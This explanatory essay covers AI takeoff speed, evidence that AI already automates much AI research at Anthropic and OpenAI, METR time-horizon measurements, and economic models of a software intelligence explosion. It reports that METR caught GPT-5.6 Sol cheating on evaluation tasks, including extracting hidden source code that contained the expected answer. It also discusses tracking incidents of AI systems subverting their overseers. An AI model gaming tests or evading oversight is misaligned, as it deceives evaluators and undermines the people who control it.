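Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, expects AI to pass through human level quickly, for reasons that have little to do with AI improving itself. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) argues that language models will never become superintelligent, but that someone will eventually discover a different learning algorithm that does. His evidence that one exists is the human cortex, which he regards as a more or less uniform learning system repeated about 100 million times. The genome that specifies the brain is small, and people invented farming, computers and rockets with the same brain design. A person can learn to control an unfamiliar robot without a redesigned brain, and Byrnes expects the new AI to pick up skills in the same way.

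He guesses that once such an AI can do anything impressive, reaching superintelligence will take between zero and 30 more person-years of research. The corresponding figure in *AI 2027* is millions. He says language models reach a useful level quickly because they imitate human writing, and then have trouble going further. An AI that learns without such imitation would look useless for most of its development. By the time it understood things as well as people do, it would have solved nearly all the problems that kept it from doing better. AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human and very little more to pass it.

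Byrnes explains the contrast with a formula from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which the rate of improvement equals the effort applied divided by the difficulty of improving further. The *AI 2027* forecasters think the difficulty is high and rising, but that automated researchers will raise the effort even faster. Byrnes thinks the difficulty will be low, so an ordinary amount of human effort is enough. He expects the whole transition to take zero to two years, possibly happening within a single training run on far less hardware than language models need. He also expects AI to be able to survive without people almost as soon as AGI exists, so the thresholds nearly coincide in his scenario.

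He rejects the suggestion that AI's early advantages merely compensate for its weaknesses. He argues that a smooth path requires a particular weakness that is slow to fix, one that lets the AI do impressive things yet keeps it from superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't think of one. The challenge is fair, but slow feedback is one candidate. AlphaZero could play millions of games and learn at once who had won, while a scientist may wait months for the result of an experiment. A few years of mediocre AI wouldn't reassure him either, because a far better system could still outbid or crush all the mediocre ones.

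The cortex is good evidence that a powerful learning algorithm exists, but much weaker evidence for the estimate of 30 person-years, since nobody has yet built such an algorithm and counted. Byrnes's low opinion of language models also now looks mistaken in one respect. He expected them to remain helpful tools, like search engines, and he used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a valuable problem that can resist everyone for a long time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, credits its proof to Claude and Levent Alpoge. If language models can help prove the Riemann hypothesis, they might also help find Byrnes's new algorithm, which would then appear in a world that already had very strong AI. Byrnes has said he isn't sure he would care, because he is worried about what happens afterwards. He thought the new kind of AI was probably 5 to 25 years away.

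### Whether speed matters

Yudkowsky and Soares say takeoff speed doesn't affect the outcome, only how soon people have to act. They compare waiting until AI is slightly better than everyone at everything to watching early hominids make fire and asking to be woken when they were halfway to the moon.

A slow transition is as bad as a fast one only under some strong assumptions: people keep building more capable systems throughout the slow years, what they learn from weaker AI fails on the first critical try, and the weaker systems can't help much. Yet if AI starts to plot against people long before it could win, researchers will have real cases to study, and if it starts only long after it could have won, they will have had very capable assistants that weren't plotting.

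The claim that speed is irrelevant implies that a few extra years of roughly human-level AI would be worth very little. If researchers have a 15% chance each year of finding a way to make that AI's successors safe, their overall chance rises from 15% after one year to about 56% after five. If the yearly chance is 1%, the overall chance after five years is only about 5%, and speed hardly matters. Even Bensinger thinks that much more time would help, writing that he would be "outright optimistic" if he learned AGI was 200 years away.

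## How much research and engineering AI does now

As of December 2026, AI writes most of the code at the companies that build it, and it can run many experiments once people specify them. People still set the research priorities and decide which results to trust. Much of the evidence for premise 1 comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which measured their own staff using their own products. Results from independent tests are more mixed.

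### Eight times the code

Before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, AI wrote a few percent of the code that the company approved and added to its main codebase. By May 2026 the share was over 80%, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. This probably understates AI's part, because ordinary software automatically generated some of the remaining code. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer also added eight times as much code a day as in 2024.

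Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. Some of the extra code also does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude, Anthropic's AI model, produced over 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer overseeing it estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes didn't save Anthropic four years of labour, though, because it would probably never have given anyone the job.

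Coding is also only part of an engineer's work. Suppose it takes up half the day and AI makes it eight times faster. The engineer then gets through about 1.8 times as much work, and even instant coding would only double it. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, points out that such a strict bottleneck would also limit the amount of code. If every piece of work needed a fixed amount of thinking and discussion, and these took half the day, code output could at most double. Code output actually rose eightfold, so unless coding used to fill nearly the whole day, engineers must now be writing much more code per decision, and the additional lines are probably worth less.

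Staff surveys are inconclusive about how much AI contributes to research. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview, then its best model. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. In May, METR (2026) argued that an earlier survey, in Anthropic's February risk report, provided little evidence about risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR had also found in earlier research that people answer such questions inaccurately.

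AI progress depends on compute as well as labour, so even a correct measure of how much AI speeds up researchers' work would not show how much it speeds up progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that researchers would have to work about five times faster to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic had estimated that a doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it was observing.

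METR has since tried to measure the pace of model improvement itself. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main estimate, which is that scores on an index of many benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, this means AI has added about 70% to the old pace, much less than the 700% rise in code output per engineer at Anthropic.

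That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR is confident, however, that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but METR's finding is narrower because it concerns well-specified tasks. Outsiders also can't check METR's reasoning in full because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

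### Running experiments

AI has made its clearest gains on experiments where somebody else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 averaged about three times the original speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach four times the original speed.

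On this task, AI is far ahead of one skilled researcher working for a day, though Anthropic gives no figure for what its best engineers could do in a month. The size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the original code was, and real training runs will not become 52 times faster. The task also suits AI unusually well, because every attempt gets a clear score as soon as the code has run.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* looks more broadly at how much of the company's AI research AI carries out. Chan and colleagues report that the share of this work AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Some of this work may be ambitious. In April, Anthropic's agents did better than two human researchers on an open problem in AI safety, although people chose the problem and the scoring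 rules.

AI's share rose quickly, from 1% to 26% in five months, but people may be doing as much work as before. If they kept producing 99 units of work while AI went from one unit to 35, AI's share would rise by this much. The remaining 74% may include the parts that are hardest to automate, so the share could stop rising well short of 100%.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents in its research organisation ran for 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour in mid-August, where an agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running. Before June, agents ran for fewer hours than people worked. The median researcher by agent use now uses more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices. Researchers are also running more experiments each than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, though part of that increase may come from compute, which also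 grew a lot. An hour of an agent's running time may be worth much more or much less than an hour of a person's work, because agents work fast but can spend hours on an approach that a person would have dropped.

The agents' success rate is more informative. OpenAI used an AI classifier to assess the tasks that researchers gave the agents, and success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. But over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which makes the figures cleaner but may exclude the research tasks that need the most judgement.

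OpenAI says it has reached its goal of building an automated research intern. By this it means AI that does clearly specified pieces of research while people direct it, and some of those pieces would keep a skilled researcher busy for a few days. This definition allows for a good deal of human help.

Results on debugging are especially uneven. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the machines and little else. Claude found the setting that was causing the crashes and confirmed a fix in about two hours, which would normally have taken a person two to three days. Anthropic puts Claude's success rate on its most open-ended coding tasks at 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, although a copy of Claude judges which sessions succeeded. At OpenAI, attendance has fallen at the office hours that several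 teams set up for researchers with broken experiments, and one team has stopped holding them. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, still fails some of the company's own debugging tasks.

### Time horizons

The best-known independent measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. A model with a one-week horizon might finish a week-long task in an hour, or might be unable to work usefully for a week on anything. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives horizons for 50% and 80% success rates, based on more than a hundred software tasks.

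METR first times people on the tasks and then runs each model about eight times on each one. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, it then fits a logistic curve, which predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. One way to write the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a human expert needs, h is the 50% time horizon and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is eight hours and b is 1. The model then succeeds on half of eight-hour tasks, a third of 16-hour tasks and 80% of two-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon is two hours, so anybody who needs reliable work should pay little attention to the eight.

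METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the 50% time horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. Growth has since sped up. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could manage tasks that take a person about four minutes, and two years later Claude Opus 4.6 could manage tasks of 12 hours. METR updated its figures in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year. Extrapolating from a similar rate, Chan and colleagues project a horizon of several months by mid-2028.

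Longer horizons are harder to measure. In January METR (2026) acknowledged that its task set had relatively few tasks hard enough to test the latest models, and it could later say only that Mythos Preview's horizon was "at least" 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the November update, which adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer. Timing enough experts on week-long tasks would be slow and expensive, so the newest horizons rely more on estimates than the early ones did.

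Models also cheat. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon varied so much with how it detected and treated cheating attempts that no single figure would have meant much. This kind of cheating takes skill, but it would have been useless to a company that wanted the task done.

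### From passing tests to doing the job

A model can also pass a test without cheating and still write code that isn't good enough to use. In SWE-bench, a standard test of software engineering, a model gets a real bug report and has to change the code so that the bug is fixed and the project's own tests pass. In two years, models went from solving a few percent of these problems to solving nearly all that are solvable. But a March 2026 study by Whitfill, Wu and colleagues found that project maintainers would not merge many of the changes that passed. A change that fixes the bug can still be hard for the next engineer to understand, or break something the tests don't cover.

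PostTrainBench, which is closer to AI research, tests whether agents can carry out post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. Chan and colleagues count it and METR's time horizons as evidence that the best systems now complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The six included the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's index of benchmarks, so a model can lead on benchmarks and still fall short of what an employer wants. But the tasks come from one small organisation that writes about AI and does not build it, so the findings may not apply to a company whose experiments mostly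 produce numerical results.

### Research judgement

The work still left to humans is mostly research judgement, according to Anthropic, which has tried to measure how quickly AI is catching up. Its staff looked through real working sessions from early 2026 and found 129 moments where a researcher took a detour before the session got back on track. They showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked what to do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better step. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

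Those comparisons cover only moments when the researcher chose poorly. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 other moments, where the researcher's next move was already strong, and the models won only about 20% of the time. If one in five of a researcher's decisions were a detour and the rest were strong, a model that won 64% of the comparisons on detours and 20% on strong decisions would win about 29% overall. Also, nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge knew how the researcher's choice had turned out but could only guess about the alternative.

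The rise from 51% to 64% is still informative because both models were tested on the same moments. A model that often suggests a better idea when a researcher is about to waste a day would be a good adviser, provided the researcher could tell when to follow it, but a poor replacement for the researcher.

METR's November tests also included work that calls for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its employees considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. At OpenAI, high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the text agents produced in August. This measure may understate how much planning agents do, since a plan for a month's work may fit on a page while the code for it runs to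 thousands of lines.

People disagree about how long this gap will last. *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, suggests that research judgement may be one more thing that AI is bad at for a time and then learns, as it learned to explain why a joke is funny. Favaro and Clark also think the gap matters less than it appears to, because ideas as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart, and most progress in between consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. But they concede that the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one might not come from more compute and data.

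The main reason to expect a lasting gap is that the method companies used to improve their models at coding and mathematics is much harder to apply to choosing a new research direction. In that method, reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever succeeded, but no computer can check whether a new research direction is a good choice. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised to see models fall short on open-ended tasks.

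Some kinds of research judgement are easier for AI to learn than others. A company that runs thousands of experiments can use the records to train a model to predict how a proposed idea will turn out, and AI already does this better than human experts in some situations. Decisions about what a whole team should work on next year are far rarer, and nobody finds out what would have happened if the team had chosen differently. People will probably keep making those decisions for longer, but there is little evidence so far about how much longer.

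Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's internal figures and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Todd's forecast may be right, but it assumes that the last quarter of the work will be as easy to automate as the first.

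### What companies could report

Outsiders trying to tell whether the gap is closing depend mostly on what the companies choose to publish. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that existing benchmarks and other evidence are not enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research. It also concludes that information from inside the companies comes almost entirely from patchy voluntary releases.

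One proposal is for companies and independent researchers to track a standard set of indicators, including the capital share of research spending, which is the proportion spent on things like compute rather than people. This share should rise if agents replace researchers, but it would also rise if a company bought more chips for larger training runs, so it is hard to interpret without a breakdown. Chan and colleagues want companies to report separately what they spend on staff, on compute for experiments and on compute for running AI researchers.

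Another indicator is the number of incidents in which AI systems subvert the people or controls overseeing them. A rising count could mean that the systems are behaving worse, that companies are running more of them, or that monitoring has improved. The count would be more useful alongside the number of agents running and the share of their activity that somebody checks. Anthropic has begun to publish figures on how well it oversees its agents, how it allocates compute, and how much of its research AI performs.

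How researchers spend their time is the most direct indicator of whether AI is taking over research judgement. If they stopped coding but spent as many hours as before choosing problems and interpreting results, AI would have automated little beyond building and testing. If those hours also fell, and the company's progress did not slow, agents would be taking over the judgement too.

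## Whether automated AI research would speed itself up

Once AI could do all of AI research, each improvement in AI would provide more and better researchers, who would then improve AI further. Whether this feedback loop produces the sharp speed-up in premise 2 depends on how large the AI workforce is at the start and whether the loop gets stronger or weaker with each cycle.

Feedback loops like this are common and usually harmless. For example, faster chips run better chip-design software, which helps engineers design faster chips. Chan and colleagues think AI may be different because it could do nearly all the work of making its successor. The loop is also faster for software, since a company can use a better model for research almost as soon as it exists, while a better chip must first be manufactured. Chan and colleagues therefore worry mainly about a software intelligence explosion,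 a sharp acceleration of AI progress driven by AI improving AI software while the stock of hardware stays roughly fixed.

### Twenty million researchers

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's hardware alone could do the work of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. They divide 10^13 tokens a day by 5 × 10^5 tokens for each researcher's day of work.

This estimate counts hardware that OpenAI now uses to serve its customers, and it may be far too high at first. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, points out that early systems might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thinking. At that rate, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

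The workforce could also consist of far fewer than 20 million agents, each working faster. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) assumes agents that each write about 1,000 tokens a second. At that speed OpenAI's hardware would support only about 116,000 agents, but each would do more than 170 researcher-days of work every day.

From then on, the workforce would grow as the software became cheaper to run. Prices have been falling 9-fold to 900-fold a year. At those rates, a fixed budget would pay for 100 times as many researchers after eight months to two years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

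### More researchers, harder ideas

More researchers do not guarantee faster progress, because the easy ideas are found first. In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, keeping the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers.

Eth and Davidson use a toy model to show how software progress can slow down even as the AI workforce grows. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same hardware can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months.

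Suppose instead that the second doubling takes only three papers, and each later doubling takes 1.5 times as many as the one before. The doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then a little over 1, and the model reaches infinite efficiency after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both versions, but progress speeds up if the number of papers needed per doubling grows more slowly than the workforce, which doubles each time.

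Chan and colleagues use an equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software and dA/dt is how fast it improves. E is the effective amount of research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice the labour gives twice the progress. If it is 0.8, twice the labour gives only 74% more, because researchers duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate:

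(1/A) × dA/dt = E^λ / A^β

More labour makes software quality grow faster, but growth slows as the software improves. If β is 1, the growth rate a fixed team can achieve halves each time software quality doubles.

Full automation ties E to A. Suppose A measures how cheaply the software runs. When A doubles, each AI researcher needs half as much compute, so the same hardware runs twice as many and E doubles too. Suppose instead that the software improves by becoming more capable. E still doubles on the questionable assumption that a model twice as good is worth two of the old ones. Either way E = kA, where k is a constant, and the growth rate becomes

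k^λ × A^(λ−β)

This rises with A if λ is greater than β. The ratio r = λ/β is the returns to research effort. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Lermen uses a simpler model in which capability grows in proportion to its current level. This is the case where r is exactly 1, so progress is exponential at a constant rate.

### Two worked cases

Chan and colleagues consider a case where λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, averages of published estimates for three fields of AI, so r is about 1.39. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months because that is about how often better software alone has recently halved the compute needed to train a model to a given standard. Progress becomes ten times faster after 8.5 doublings, and nine doublings take about 17 months.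 At that point, a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

If λ is 0.8 and β is 1.0, then r is 0.8 and each doubling takes 2^0.2 times as long as the last, or about 15% longer.

| Doubling | λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 | λ = 0.8, β = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Second | 3.4 months | 5.2 months |
| Third | 2.6 months | 5.9 months |
| Sixth | 1.2 months | 9.0 months |
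| Ninth | 0.5 months | 13.6 months |
| All nine together | 17 months | 75 months |

The value of 1.40 for λ is strange. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as if they helped each other more than they got in each other's way. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) describes λ as at most 1 in this kind of model. If λ is 1 and r stays at 1.39, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17. So r determines whether progress accelerates, but how quickly it accelerates also depends on λ.

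If the first case continues beyond nine doublings, the software becomes infinitely good after about 19 months. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this. He attributes part of the problem to the assumption that AI improves continuously. In practice it improves in rounds, because each improvement has to be designed, built and put to use before it can help with the next. He calls the length of a round the generation time.

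An old example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff shows why generation time matters. AI takes over the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and the speed becomes infinite after four years. This result requires the rounds to become arbitrarily short. If each round takes at least a week, for example, at most about 52 fit into a year, and the speed stays finite because each improvement is finite.

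Growth can still be faster than exponential under this limit, since each round may add proportionally more than the last. But Ord finds it plausible that progress will instead speed up as machines replace people and generation times fall, then settle into a new exponential, much steeper than today's, once the generation time reaches its minimum. Improvement would level off as the software nears its limits. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* also includes such limits, with returns to research worsening as the software approaches them. In both accounts the explosion ends, though perhaps only after AI has far surpassed people.

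### Estimating r

The figures in the first worked case come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They measured research effort by the number of papers published in each field or, as Chan and colleagues describe it, the number of people who had published there. They then compared its growth with estimates of how fast the software became more efficient. If efficiency doubles twice each time effort doubles, r is 2.

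The central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so both include values at which progress would slow down.

Ho and Whitfill also measured research effort by OpenAI's staff and compute from 2022 to 2025. Compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold. About two thirds of research spending goes on compute, so total inputs, weighted by share of spending, grew about 3.2-fold a year. Software efficiency grew about threefold a year, which makes r about 0.96. If experiments depend on compute in proportion to its share of spending, fixed hardware would cut each of their estimates of r to about a third of its value, leaving every one below 1.

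Eth and Davidson, who also co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues, had already cited estimates for other kinds of software. The central values were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation), 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. These estimates provide limited additional evidence because they come from Epoch AI, which also published Ho and Whitfill's work, and the methods are similar.

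The most serious doubt about the estimates is that compute was growing very fast in the years they cover. Some software improvements help mainly in large training runs. The transformer, for example, greatly outperforms older designs when there is a lot of compute, but only slightly when there is little. Part of what looks like software progress may therefore be due to hardware, and r would be lower if hardware stopped growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme version, in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough compute to exploit them, and after that new ideas add nothing until there is more hardware. The paper also gives a reason why this may be too pessimistic. Researchers may have found ideas that suit large training runs because they expected to have the compute for them, and AI working with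 fixed hardware could look for other ideas.

Paper counts are also a poor measure of labour. Language models use residual connections, which owe a lot to computer vision research that a count of language papers leaves out. If effort in neighbouring fields grew more slowly than effort in language modelling, including it would raise r. But counting every paper in those fields would include a lot of work that never helped language models.

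The estimates of r are based on the efficiency of training, but the size of the workforce depends on the efficiency of running models, and nobody knows whether the returns are similar. The capability of each copy may also matter more than the number of copies. Ho and Whitfill remark that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a 2019 language model that could barely hold a conversation, would arguably have little impact on the world. If intelligence is worth much more than numbers, r could be higher than the estimates. It could also be lower, because intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than efficiency.

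All these estimates are based on human research, and AI may run out of ideas sooner. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that picks only low-hanging apples: it finds the easy improvements but not the harder ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but progress roughly stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. The agents' results come from a single run, and a better model might find harder improvements. Still, unlike counts of human papers, the experiment directly tests whether more AI labour produces more progress.

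Chan and colleagues conclude that diminishing returns would not prevent an intelligence explosion, though they acknowledge that the data are limited. Their conclusion seems stronger than the evidence supports, because they rely on the estimates from paper counts, and the estimate from OpenAI's own inputs falls just short of 1 even before any correction for fixed hardware. An r above 1 is plausible, but nobody has shown that it is likely.

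### How close present gains are

Cunningham and colleagues study how strong the loop already is, before full automation. They define self-sustaining acceleration as the point where AI systems can accelerate AI progress without growth in outside inputs, such as human labour or training compute. Chan and colleagues regard this as necessary for a software intelligence explosion.

The loop has three links, and the acceleration sustains itself if their strengths multiply to more than 1:

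- The first link is from research effort to software efficiency. Both have roughly tripled each year, so its strength is about 1.
- The second is from efficiency to capability, which the paper measures with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks. A doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points, which corresponds to a strength of about 6.5.
- The third is from capability back to research effort, and there is almost no direct evidence about it.

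For the product to exceed 1, the third link must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index must add about 15% to research effort. A doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 points, which at that rate roughly doubles research effort, so this is the same condition as in the toy model. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

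The best available figure is a productivity gain of about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than the model Anthropic released with its coding agent in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which is about 9% a point when compounded over those 16 points. To reach the threshold, they would have had to become about nine times as productive.

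Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and it applies only to human labour. If labour makes up a third of the inputs to research, a fourfold gain in labour raises total research effort by only about 3% per point.

But 9% is an average over a period when the benefit was rising. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, the recent figure would be 19%, which is above the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain. One of the estimates Cunningham and colleagues list is that software efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If that is right and research inputs only tripled, the threshold would be about 7%, which is below the 9% average.

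Nobody appears to know whether the companies have passed the threshold, though they were probably still below it in mid-2026. In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

Better data would narrow the range but might not settle the question. Ord shows that without strong assumptions about the shape of future growth, measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because the returns may change later. How fast progress appears also depends on the measure. If a chess program's rating rises by the same amount each year, its progress is linear in rating but exponential in its odds of beating a fixed opponent. METR's time horizon could even become infinite without an explosion, if a system became perfectly reliable at the kinds of task tested while remaining poor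 at others.

A self-sustaining acceleration might also be confined to work that a computer can check quickly, such as mathematics and making algorithms more efficient. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than an acceleration in all kinds of work. AI might then keep improving on AI research benchmarks without improving much at messier work. The acceleration could still spread to other work, for example if a narrow system discovered how to learn from far less data.

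The definition of self-sustaining acceleration also leaves out revenue. Better AI earns more money, which pays for more hardware, which makes better AI. A company could therefore speed up even if its software progress alone did not meet the definition.

### Fast progress without an explosion

Premise 2 could hold even if r is not above 1. Full automation could replace thousands of human researchers with the equivalent of millions, and this one-off jump would speed up progress even if the loop then weakened. Eth and Davidson guess that software might go from doubling in quality about every six months to every month or two.

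They calculate what would happen if the first doubling took one month and r were only 0.7. Each doubling would take 35% longer than the last, so the next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would still become about 30 times better in under a year. If r were 0.8, as in the case above, and the first doubling took one month, there would be about seven doublings in the first year. Seven doublings would take nearly three years at today's pace of one every 4.5 months.

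Ord similarly argues that if AI made progress ten times faster, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade's worth of advances and many of the dangers of an explosion.

Progress could also look ordinary for months even with r above 1, if the first automated researchers were so expensive that they hardly enlarged the workforce. If λ is 1.40, the first two doublings of software quality take nearly eight months, while the eighth and ninth together take about five weeks. Eth and Davidson suggest that people might slow AI research down whenever it seemed too fast and loosen the limits when it seemed too slow, much as governments imposed and lifted COVID restrictions. That would be hard in the last few months of such an acceleration, when software quality could double twice before a government agreed on a response.

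## What could slow the feedback loop

The growth model leaves out several constraints on AI research besides the number of researchers. Chan and colleagues name compute for experiments, training data, tasks that AI cannot do, and steps that take a long time however many researchers there are. Any of these might stop progress from accelerating, cap its speed or merely delay the acceleration.

### Compute for experiments

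Millions of automated researchers would have to share the hardware that a few thousand people now use for experiments. How much this matters depends on whether compute and research labour are substitutes or complements. They are substitutes if more labour can make up for less compute, for instance by designing smaller experiments that answer the same question. They are complements if each is of little use without the other, in the way that a delivery firm with ten vans gains nothing from a thousandth driver.

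Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). Inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. Suppose labour and compute start out equally important, and a company gets 100 times as much labour with the same compute. If σ is 2, its total research effort rises about 30-fold. If σ is 0.5, its research effort not quite doubles, and even infinite labour would only double it.

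Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what this means for the feedback loop. If σ is above 1, progress explodes when r is above 1, as before. If σ is below 1, fixed compute caps research effort, and progress explodes only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. They find this implausible because it would mean that a fixed staff of human researchers could cause an explosion without AI.

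They estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to prices between 2014 and 2024, using 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and the companies bought far more of it per employee, as buyers do when two inputs are substitutes. The resulting estimate of σ is 2.58.

Their other calculation counts experiments instead of raw compute. If small experiments reveal little about large models, a company has to test ideas at close to the size of its best model. The number of these experiments it can run depends on its research compute divided by its training compute. As models grew, the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, yet the companies devoted a growing share of their spending to compute. This calculation gives a σ of −0.10. The economic model doesn't allow negative values,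 but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The same 27 observations therefore imply either that compute is a mild constraint or that it is nearly an absolute one, and Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two. The first calculation uses better data, but if it were right, allowing for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer. The second depends on a very rough assumption, because they took the ratio of research to training spending at one company in one year (1:3 at OpenAI in 2024) and applied it to all four companies throughout. In effect, they assumed that the number of full-size experiments never changed, and they say this estimate in particular "could be badly wrong".

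More efficient software alone does not remove the constraint. A method that doubles what each chip can do makes experiments twice as powerful, but it also doubles the effective size of the model those experiments have to match.

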